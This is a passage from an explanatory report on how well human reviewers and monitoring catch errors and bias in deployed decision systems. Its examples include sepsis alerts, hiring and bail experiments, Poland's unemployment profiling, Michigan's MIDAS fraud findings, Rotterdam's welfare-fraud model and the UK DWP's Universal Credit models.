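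Nurses were the first to notice the rise in alerts. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an article from the university's medical centre, Piatek quotes the committee's head, Karandeep Singh, as saying that nurses had reported levels that "felt untenable". Their complaints led the hospital to pause the alerts. The nurses could see the problem without knowing any outcomes, because excess alerts interrupt everyone who has to answer them. The hospital also had a committee with the power to receive such complaints and act on them.

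The nurses were right about the number of alerts. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

It is less certain that the model's accuracy had fallen, because Wong and colleagues did not measure it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and more of them may really have been at risk. Switching off the alerts could still have been sensible, because staff can respond to only so many and the hospital's routines for treating sepsis assumed a bacterial infection.

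Complaints also reveal drift only when it causes extra alerts. If the pandemic had made the model miss patients it used to flag, the wards would have received fewer alerts, and probably nobody would have complained.

Reviewers can be more useful for reporting the causes of drift than for measuring it. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to tell the committee when a laboratory test changes, when staff start using a new form, or when patients differ from those the hospital usually sees. A nurse may know about such a change on the day it happens, weeks before the data could show its effect on accuracy. Finlayson and colleagues also say the hospital should make concerns easy to report and tell whoever reports one what came of it.

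### When the records agree with the AI

Pooling cases only helps if the recorded outcomes are right. Often the recorded outcome is the reviewer's final decision, made after seeing the AI's output. If the reviewer accepts a wrong output, the AI is recorded as correct.

An agency can miss drift if it measures its AI's accuracy by how often the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, because that figure is just one minus the override rate. Suppose the AI is 90% accurate, and reviewers catch half of its errors and never override a correct output. They override 5% of cases, so the AI appears to be 95% accurate. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 80%, and the reviewers, who have grown used to trusting it, catch only a quarter of its errors, they still override 5% of cases. The AI still appears to be 95% accurate, although its true error rate has doubled and the share of wrong final decisions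 has tripled, from 5% to 15%.

Retraining on these records would teach the model to repeat the errors that reviewers had accepted. At the Mayo Clinic, specialists correct the outlines, and the team uses the corrected versions to investigate failures and build datasets for future models. This is a good way to learn from the errors specialists catch, but any error they overlook would enter the dataset as a correct answer.

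Acting on a prediction can also change what happens to the patient. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, its prediction drops to 0%. Because none of these patients received ECMO, the records match the new prediction perfectly and contain no evidence that ECMO would have saved some of them.

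Conversely, a successful model can look inaccurate. If it predicts dangerously low blood pressure and doctors prevent it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that retraining on such data can remove useful signals from the model. If doctors always responded to the warning signs, the model could learn that those signs are harmless.

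A hospital can get cleaner data by withholding the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and checking the predictions against what happens to them. But as *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* discusses, this may put those patients at risk once doctors depend on the model. Before then, the hospital can record the model's predictions without showing them to anyone. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning whole units or hospitals to use a model or go without it, though such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date by the time they finish.

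### Monitoring the model as well as the cases

Some monitoring doesn't require outcome data. A team can plot how often a model runs, what share of cases it flags, or how old the patients are, and investigate when the figure leaves its usual range. In the data from Wong and colleagues, the share of patients with a sepsis alert stayed at 9% or 10% for nine weeks, then rose to 11%, 15% and 21% over the next three weeks. A team charting that share would have had good reason to investigate by the second or third week of the rise, even if no nurse had complained. The Mayo Clinic uses such charts, and a drop to zero in a weekly count showed that its nerve-fibre model had stopped running.

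A change in the inputs doesn't always harm a model, and a model can get worse while its main performance figures look stable. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) cites examples of both. In one study, a model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, but the probabilities it gave became less accurate. This matters if doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is above 10%, because some patients will end up on the wrong side of that threshold.

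To measure accuracy, a deployer needs a qualified person to judge a random sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes this for systems that clear X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random selection of the images the AI called normal. Waiting for staff to report harm would probably not be enough, because they report few of the problems they have with medical devices. Random audits would also reveal whether a fraud score was missing fraudulent claims. They don't solve the ECMO problem, though, because nobody can observe how a patient would have fared with a different treatment.

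More accurate systems need larger audits to detect a doubling of errors. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% takes about 150 cases, but a fall from 99% to 98% takes about 800. A team that tests an unchanged model every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, should also expect two or three false alarms a year. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for methods with explicit guarantees about how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss a real change. It also argues for methods that need few cases with known answers, because finding those answers takes experts' time.

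In a 2025 brief by ONC, the US government's office for health information technology, 79% of hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after introducing them. Only 58% reported doing so for all or most of their models, and 18% of respondents didn't know. "Evaluation or monitoring" could mean anything from a weekly chart to a single check. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes monitoring in radiology as frequently manual, reactive, ad hoc and reliant on informal feedback from users. Providers of AI tools seem to plan for monitoring even less. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

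There is also little research on how well monitoring works. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies that met their criteria, and few of those monitored a system in live use. Few, if any, trials compare different ways of monitoring. There are strong statistical reasons to pool outcomes, but nobody has established how much harm pooling prevents in an ordinary hospital.

Hospitals are meanwhile adopting systems that are harder to monitor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of American hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. Its most common use was writing notes from recordings of appointments. A hospital can compare a sepsis prediction with whether the patient developed sepsis, but there are many acceptable ways to write a note, so the hospital has to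 define errors before it can count them. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) suggests that hospitals start with structured reviews by clinicians, and that teams specify how they will monitor a tool.

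## Does human review make decisions fairer?

Unequal treatment, like model drift, is rarely visible in a single file. Lawmakers still expect reviewers to deal with it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination.

A reviewer can remove a gap between groups that the AI introduced, leave it in place, or add a new one by overriding the AI more often for some groups than others.

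Suppose an AI rejects 400 of 1,000 benefit claims in each of two districts. Caseworkers then reverse 20% of the rejections in the northern district (80 claims) and 10% in the southern one (40 claims), which leaves final rejection rates of 32% in the north and 36% in the south. Even if all 120 reversals were correct, the review created a gap between the districts that wasn't in the AI's decisions.

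Reviewers who reverse the same share of the AI's rejections in every group pass on its bias. If the AI rejects 30% of claims in the north and 40% in the south, and caseworkers reverse 10% of the rejections in both, the final rejection rates are 27% and 36%. Southerners are still a third more likely to lose their claim. To bring the south down to 27%, caseworkers would have to reverse 32.5% of the rejections there.

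Unequal final rejection rates can be fair. In the first example, perhaps the AI wrongly rejected 80 northerners and only 40 southerners, and the caseworkers corrected every mistake. But the rates would look the same if the caseworkers had favoured the north. To tell which happened, the agency has to check whether the reversals were right and whether the caseworkers missed more wrong rejections in the south.

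### Passing on the AI's bias

Human reviewers can pass on almost all of an AI's bias. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. Participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White, two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The four qualified candidates were men with similarly good CVs, so anyone who rejected the unqualified one had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

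Wilson and colleagues simulated the AI's recommendations. A moderately biased AI favoured one group about as strongly as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a test, and a severely biased AI recommended candidates from only one group. The table gives the estimated chance that participants chose two White candidates and one from the other group.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
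|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the AI did. Their rate was lower than the AI's by a statistically significant amount only when the bias was severe, and even then the difference was small.

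Participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant were still sometimes swayed by its bias. Their choices hardly changed when the AI followed stereotypes by favouring White men for high-status jobs and other groups for low-status ones. When an equally severe bias went against these stereotypes, their choices shifted by 49% on average. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias as discrimination but missed the other kind.

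Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing, which measured how quickly they paired racial groups with high or low status. Employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first made choices that were about 13% less stereotypical. This is weak evidence that the test helps, because none of the individual comparisons behind the figure was statistically significant. The figure also averages over all the scenarios, including those with no AI or an unbiased one, so it doesn't establish that people became better at resisting a biased AI. Participants' scores on the test didn't predict their choices.

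The set-up made it easy to follow the AI. Participants had little time to choose between equally good candidates, so they could use the recommendation to break the tie without hiring someone worse. Candidates in most real applicant pools differ more in merit, and most participants were not experienced recruiters.

Professionals with money at stake followed an AI much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of a loan to repay. Participants who were hiring earned more for picking someone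 who had done many sums, and those who were lending earned more for picking someone who had repaid a lot. All participants knew each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a discriminatory AI that used gender and nationality in its predictions. It favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was and how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

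Participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and they followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. That is slightly above chance, but the effect adds up when recommendations consistently favour the same applicants. If every recommendation had that effect, the favoured applicants would be chosen 550 times out of 1,000 and the others 450 times.

Without AI, participants chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. The fair AI removed this preference. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the study's conference paper, describes the discriminatory AI as turning the preference into discrimination against women. In their full analysis, however, the researchers describe the average effect as less discrimination against men, and find the switch to a bias against women among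 male participants.

The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The shift was larger among Italian participants, even though they had shown no bias against Italians when they worked alone.

Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest another reason reviewers pass bias on. They saw their job as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines, and some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one of them told Gaudeul and colleagues. Most didn't know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but an employer that rewards only profitable loans shouldn't expect its loan officers to reject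 profitable discrimination on their own initiative.

### Adding a bias through overrides

The fair AI in that experiment had no preference for either nationality, but German participants who used it were still biased against Italians. Before making any choices, participants described the applicants they would favour, and they tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences affected their choices about as strongly with the fair AI as without AI.

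The researchers had worried that prejudiced people would use a fair AI's grades as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. Participants did also earn less by overriding the AI. Bankers with the fair AI got back about 107 points for every 100 they lent, and would have got about 115 by following its recommendations.

EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) explains that the researchers made the AI fair by leaving protected characteristics out of its data. This is a narrow meaning of "fair", because an AI that never sees gender can still favour men if it rewards high incomes and men earn more.

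Reviewers can also add a gap between groups without reacting to group membership. In an early demonstration, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) asked 554 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants, if released before trial, would fail to appear in court or be arrested again. Each worker read descriptions of 25 defendants, and some also saw a computer's risk score. The score did not use race, but the descriptions mentioned it.

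Participants who saw the score gave a higher estimate than the score for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of White defendants, and a lower one for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of White defendants. When Green and Chen accounted for the details of each case, race itself did not predict these departures from the score. Participants tended to raise the estimate for defendants with more previous arrests and convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average.

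The score already included that record. Suppose a defendant scores 50% partly because of five earlier arrests. A participant who reads about the arrests and raises the estimate to 60% has counted them twice. This could widen the gap between the groups even if the participant applies the same rule to every defendant.

Race did seem to matter for how strongly the score influenced people. Green and Chen measured this by comparing the average estimates for each defendant:

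influence = (estimate with the score − estimate without it) / (score − estimate without it)

If people estimate a 30% risk on their own and 44% when they see a score of 50%, the second estimate is 14 of the 20 points closer to the score, so the score's influence is 0.7. When the score was higher than people's own estimates, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for White defendants. When it was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. The difference in how much higher scores raised the estimates was small: 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for White defendants, which could be due to chance.

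These participants were members of the public, and a judge might react differently. Kentucky made judges consider risk scores in bail decisions, and an analysis that Green and Chen mention found no effect on racial disparities.

### When reviewers remove part of a gap

The best evidence that people can make an AI's results fairer comes from a real recruitment service. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, employs recruiters who search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people about vacancies. Since 2023, an AI has given them a list of 100 candidates for each job before they search, which they can check or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months.

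The study divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men. A ratio of 1 means women and men had the same chance of being contacted, and 0.7 means women's chance was 70% of men's.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the AI's list | 0.85 |

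The figure for AI alone is hypothetical. It assumes that Jobindex had contacted the AI's top candidates without asking a recruiter.

Recruiters who checked the AI's list picked some candidates from it and then searched the database themselves for others. Among the candidates they picked from the list, the ratio was 0.79, so their review had removed some of the AI's bias but left them slightly further from parity than colleagues who ignored the list. Among the candidates they added from their own search, the ratio was 0.88. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the AI's suggestions can't add candidates, so the 0.85 ratio is a poor guide to what an ordinary approval step would achieve.

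Results were also fairer where recruiters paid candidates more attention. For recruiters who used the list, the ratio was 0.73 among candidates whose summaries they saw, 0.78 among those whose CVs they opened, and 0.85 among those they contacted. It isn't obvious how they chose more fairly, because Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them. Perhaps the AI overrated something that was more common in men's CVs, and careful recruiters saw that it didn't matter. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the AI learned some of its bias from an earlier period, when recruiters could still see names and photos, so the recruiters may have been partly correcting their own past decisions.

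Recruiters chose when to check the list, which weakens the comparison between those who used it and those who skipped it. They often based that choice on how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in, so the two sets of jobs may have differed in ways that affected the ratio. Jobindex also doesn't know whom the employers hired.

A ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target either, because it compares contacted candidates with everyone in the database, whether or not they were suited to the job. But differences in occupation don't fully explain the gap between men and women. When Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same field, women were more likely than men to be contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. In childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women, their chance of being contacted was 73% of men's.

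### What a single file cannot show

After the risk experiment, Green and Chen asked participants how fair the score had been. Their answers were unrelated to how much more often the score had wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk than White defendants in the 25 cases each participant saw. Participants had looked at every case in their sample, but they could only have seen a difference in error rates by comparing across cases.

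Reviewers can see and object to some discrimination in a single file, such as when an explanation lists gender as a reason for a low grade. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could see such explanations, but they rated the discriminatory AI as no less fair than the other one. Reviewers need to see the problem and also consider it their job to correct it.

To detect a gap that arises from overrides, somebody has to count decisions. In the example with two districts, the final rejection rates were 32% and 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an agency needs about 2,200 claimants from each district. If it instead compares the reversal rates, which were 20% and 10%, it needs only about 200 rejections from each district, which would come from about 500 claimants in each. An agency that suspects its reviewers of adding bias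 should therefore look at their overrides first. A caseworker who reviews ten rejections a week, half from each district, would need 40 weeks to review that many and would have to keep a tally.

Even then, the caseworker could find nothing wrong. Suppose one caseworker reverses 20% of all rejections and a stricter colleague reverses 10%, and neither considers where a claimant lives. If the first handles the north and the second the south, the office produces the same gap of 32% to 36%, and only a manager who compares their records can find the cause.

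Counting outcomes by group requires knowing each person's group, which can conflict with keeping that information from reviewers. Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters wouldn't take it into account. As a result, Kaya and Bogers had to guess gender from first names for 36% of the CVs and could not establish it for another 23%. An employer can avoid this problem by collecting the information and letting only its auditors see it.

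### Should reviewers be able to make exceptions?

The case for human discretion is strongest when a person's circumstances don't fit the categories the AI uses. Suppose a hiring system scores a timed typing test, and an applicant with a tremor does badly. Her score may be accurate for that test but still poorly predict how she would work with a different keyboard. A reviewer who learns about the tremor can arrange another test. An audit of group averages might miss the problem, because disabilities vary so much that few applicants share hers.

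Discretion also lets people weigh things that a prediction leaves out. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) point out that many public decisions balance risk against other goals, so better predictions of risk don't necessarily lead to better decisions. An official may have good reason to accept a somewhat higher risk to keep a family together or let someone keep a job.

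The professionals interviewed for the Joint Research Centre's study thought they could judge individual situations better than an AI, especially qualities such as how somebody comes across in an interview. But in the experiment, the applicants they chose did no better than applicants picked at random. They had only the six facts that the researchers gave them and could not meet anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who can call for more information. Neither this experiment nor the other studies of race and gender tested how reviewers treat people with disabilities.

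The case against discretion is that people show mercy inconsistently. The professionals favoured applicants from their own country, and the Greek teachers in the grading experiment corrected harsh grades less generously when they thought an algorithm had given them. Caseworkers may also reverse rejections mainly for claimants who phone and explain themselves well. Claimants with equally good cases who speak the language poorly, or whose disabilities make phone calls difficult, would then get fewer reversals, even though they are among the people discretion is supposed to help.

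An agency can reduce this risk by asking what each override was based on. The applicant's tremor is a good reason to depart from the typing score because the score doesn't take it into account. But a reviewer usually shouldn't override a defendant's risk score because of previous arrests if the score already includes them. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A caseworker who saw that she reversed 20% of rejections in one district and 10% in another could look for the reason.

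Abolishing discretion would make the two districts' rejection rates equal again, but at 40%. For every 1,000 claimants in each district, 80 northerners and 40 southerners would lose benefits that the caseworkers had restored. If those reversals were right, it would be fairer to keep them and look for other southerners the caseworkers should have helped.

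## Do caseworkers correct welfare and employment algorithms?

A caseworker can restore a lost benefit only if they open the file and are willing to change the result. Clerks in Polish job centres could change any result their software gave them, but early figures show they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. In Rotterdam, a model chose whom officials investigated for welfare fraud, so investigators could apply their own judgment only after people had been picked.

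### Selection is a decision too

Public bodies use these systems to score applications before staff approve or refuse them, to select existing claimants for investigation, and to sort people into groups that get different levels of help. Even when a person makes every final decision, they have much less control over the outcome if the software has already chosen the cases.

Suppose an office has 10,000 claimants in the north and 10,000 in the south, and has overpaid 1,000 people in each district. A model refers 20% of the northerners and 10% of the southerners to investigators, and within each district it does no better than chance. Investigators who never make a mistake will find 200 overpayments in the north and 100 in the south. They will also clear 1,800 northerners and 900 southerners, after asking all of them for bank statements.

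Every final decision in this example is right, but northerners were twice as likely to be investigated, and overpaid northerners were twice as likely to have to pay the money back. Someone has to change the rule that selects the files, because investigators can't fix this disparity by reviewing each file more carefully.

### Sorting the unemployed in Poland

In 2014 Poland's government introduced a scoring system in its job centres, which operate in almost 350 towns and cities. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the system used 24 pieces of information about each unemployed person. Eight of them, including age, gender, disability and length of unemployment, came from the person's registration. A clerk collected the other 16 in an interview that sounded open-ended, but had to record each answer by choosing from a list, such as one with 22 options for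 the main obstacle to returning to work.

The software gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people it treated as harder to employ. It added the points into two totals, one for a person's "distance from the labour market" and one for their "readiness" to enter it, and used these to suggest one of three profiles:

| Profile | Who was in it | Share of the unemployed | Help available |
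|---|---|---|---|
| I | Qualified people likely to find work soon | 2–5% | Little attention, but possibly training vouchers or money to start a business |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | About two thirds | Most of the job centres' resources |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction | About 30% | Very little in practice |

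The labour ministry had adjusted the formula to divide the unemployed in proportions it chose beforehand, at first aiming for 20%, 60% and 20%, without estimating anyone's chance of finding a job. In one scored question, the clerk asked what a person could do to improve their chances of finding work. One of the listed answers was to work without a contract, which the ministry's handbook treated as a sign of a good attitude, although Polish law requires a written contract. A clerk who objected could reject the resulting profile but could not change the points.

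The profile was officially only advice, and the clerk could refuse it. Clerks did so in just under 1% of cases in the early statistics, and in less than 4% in a later count. According to AlgorithmWatch, they mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The software also required a written justification only from clerks who disagreed with it, so agreeing was quicker and safer.

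Polish law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the profiling system worked, challenge its result or demand that a person intervene. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, had to go to court before it could publish the interview questions and scoring rules. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective. It also found the system potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile.

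In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system on the narrower ground that Parliament should have specified in law which personal data it could use, instead of leaving this to the government. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The auditors and judges therefore did far more to stop it than the clerks who could reject its results.

### Why the clerks went along with it

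*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why Polish clerks who were critical of the algorithm were still reluctant to override it. It found that their reluctance depended heavily on context. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), a later article on the same system, groups the influences on oversight into four types, related to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

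The policy was ambiguous because the ministry wanted staff to have the final say but also to decide more uniformly. A clerk who often overrode the software would have been using that final say in a way that made decisions less uniform.

How much weight the computer's output carried depended partly on managers, who interpreted the policy for their own offices and set the working conditions. AlgorithmWatch describes many offices where the computer's decision was final and others where its profile was one part of a wider assessment. The offices used the same software, so its design can't explain these differences.

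Clerks also differed in how much responsibility they took for the decision, which is part of professionalism. The technology limited all of them because the form had room for only one main obstacle, while an interview could reveal several connected problems.

Some clerks got round the system without openly overriding it. Suppose a clerk thinks that a man with a bad back belongs in the second profile, but the software puts him in the third. The clerk can go back and select a different main obstacle, and the software may then suggest the second profile. If it does, the clerk has corrected the result, but the records show no override, so the clerk and the software appear to have agreed.

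Workarounds like this may get a person the right help, but they put a false answer in the file, and nobody can check whether the clerk does the same for everyone. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe these practices as invisible, so it is hard to know how often clerks used them.

### What a low override rate proves

If clerks override 1% of results, whether that is a failure depends on how often the software is wrong. If it is wrong in 20% of cases, the overrides corrected at most 5% of its errors. If it is wrong in only 1% of cases, they might have corrected every error.

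A low override rate alone doesn't show that caseworkers are rubber-stamping results or that the software is accurate. Nobody can calculate what share of wrong profiles the Polish clerks caught, because there was no independent measure of which profile was right. The law said only that the help should be appropriate to the person's needs.

The clerks' agreement with the software probably doesn't explain why they accepted 99% of its profiles. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. A job centre could hold these views without thinking the individual profiles were wrong, but the results would be surprising if the software were right 99% of the time.

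Blind audits can reveal drift, and an agency could also record every answer that a clerk changed after seeing the first result. If many of these changes moved people from the third profile to the second, the agency would know that its override rate understated how often clerks changed the result.

### Michigan's fraud findings with and without a person

Michigan has the best public figures for comparing decisions by software alone with decisions that also involved a person. Its MIDAS system accused people of unemployment fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an early review by the state, which, according to the Associated Press (2017), had covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases. The rate was somewhat lower once the state had finished. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination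 cases* (2017) gives these figures for people who had not appealed:

| How the agency originally reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Fraud findings that involved an investigator were wrong 44% of the time, about half the error rate of findings that did not. This is encouraging for human review, but the error rate is still far too high.

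The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the investigators, because they may have received stronger cases. The table also leaves out any accusations they dropped, because the state reviewed only cases that ended in a fraud penalty.

These omissions matter because the published figures are consistent with investigators catching most of the wrong accusations or hardly any. Suppose they received the same mix of cases as the software, with 85 wrong accusations in every 100, and kept all 15 correct ones. To end up with 44% of their findings wrong, they must have dropped about 73 of the wrong ones, a very good catch rate of 86%. But if their cases were much stronger to begin with, they may have caught hardly any. Even a catch rate of 86% wouldn't make such a bad system acceptable, because about 12 wrong accusations would remain alongside the 15 correct ones.

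### Errors that a reviewer inherits

A partial count from May 2017 helps explain why so many errors got past the staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them (47.5%), and in 72% of those reversals the original finding had relied on averaging a person's wages over a quarter.

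Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging spreads the wages over the whole quarter, at $500 a week. The cook truthfully reported earning nothing in those eight weeks, but appears to have hidden $4,000. An investigator who checks the claim against the averaged wages will find the same $4,000 discrepancy. To discover the mistake, the investigator has to ask the employer what the cook earned each week.

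The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. Software can find a mismatch between two records, but it is much harder to tell from the mismatch whether somebody lied or misunderstood a form. A caseworker who talks to the claimant is better placed to judge this, provided they talk before the penalty is imposed.

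Michigan's agency often corrected wrong fraud findings years later, if at all. It stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, but did not finish reviewing the old findings until August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Refunds can't undo what happened to people while they went without the money.

Australia's Robodebt scheme also averaged incomes, on a larger scale. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between tax records and benefit claims, and could ask employers for payslips. From 2015, the government increasingly replaced this work with an automated process that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year and left the person to disprove the resulting debt. The Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 put the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion or more, against about 433,000 people. Removing the human checks did great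 damage, but Michigan's use of averaged wages suggests that restoring human review would have helped only if staff had sought payslips, because approving the averaged figures by hand would have produced the same debts.

### Rotterdam's list of suspects

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a fraud-risk model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated those at the top, on average about 1,000 people. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and neighbourhood. Caseworkers also supplied some of the inputs through subjective assessments, including comments on people's physical appearance.

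A caseworker's impression could therefore help put someone under investigation years later. If the investigator read the same caseworker's notes, the score and the notes would seem to support each other, although both came from one person's opinion.

The model learned from the city's past investigations, each labelled as fraud or no fraud. The fraud label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. It also depended on what investigators had found, so if they had searched some homes more thoroughly than others, the model could learn to flag people similar to the residents of those homes.

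Lighthouse Reports tested how particular characteristics affected the model's scores. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They repeated this for the other inputs. Overall, the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people, and people with money problems or addictions. Poor Dutch also raised the score, and language is a common proxy for ethnicity. The journalists had no figures on accuracy by group, so they could not check whether the groups with higher scores had broken the rules more often.

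The model did not perform well at its main task either. The city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. If random checks found violations in 10 of every 100 cases, a model that did 50% better would find them in 15, and the other 85 people would be investigated for nothing.

Good investigators could have cleared those 85 people and protected their benefits, but only after investigating them. In some cases that meant a home visit where officials reportedly searched through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Investigators also could not have found violations among people the model ranked low. If 10% of the 30,000 recipients had broken a rule, investigators would have found 150 of them in the 1,000 investigations and missed the other 2,850.

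Rotterdam's code included a script that could have detected part of the problem. It was designed to test whether the high-risk group contained too many people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021 after similar internal tests found bias that the city could not remove.

### Britain's new test

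Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that helps identify which claims staff should review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). The department says that staff will make all the decisions.

A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked the department how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The department gave none of the requested figures. Its reply is compatible with the new test if a review counts as a check on accuracy and not as a fraud investigation, but that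 distinction may matter little to a claimant who has to produce the documents.

The department has published more about an older model. It scores requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit money, and sends the riskiest requests to staff, who approve or refuse them. Staff don't see the score, aren't told that the model sent the request, and also receive requests from a control group. They therefore can't anchor on the model's output, a common problem that also affected radiologists who were shown a suggested rating.

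A fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared how often the model flagged different groups in 2024–25 with how often staff then refused them:

| Group | Chance of being flagged | Chance of refusal once flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals, relative to UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16–24, relative to ages 35–44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55–65, relative to ages 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |

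Staff review seems to have helped older applicants. The model flagged them far more often than people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused a much smaller share of those flagged, so the gap in refusals was much smaller than the gap in flags. Older applicants still faced more checks. Suppose the model flags 100 of every 10,000 applicants aged 35 to 44, and staff refuse half of those flagged. At the department's ratios, the model would flag 280 of every 10,000 applicants aged 55 to 65, and staff would refuse about 81 and approve about 199, compared with 50 approvals in the younger group. About four times as many older applicants would have waited for a check they turned out not to need.

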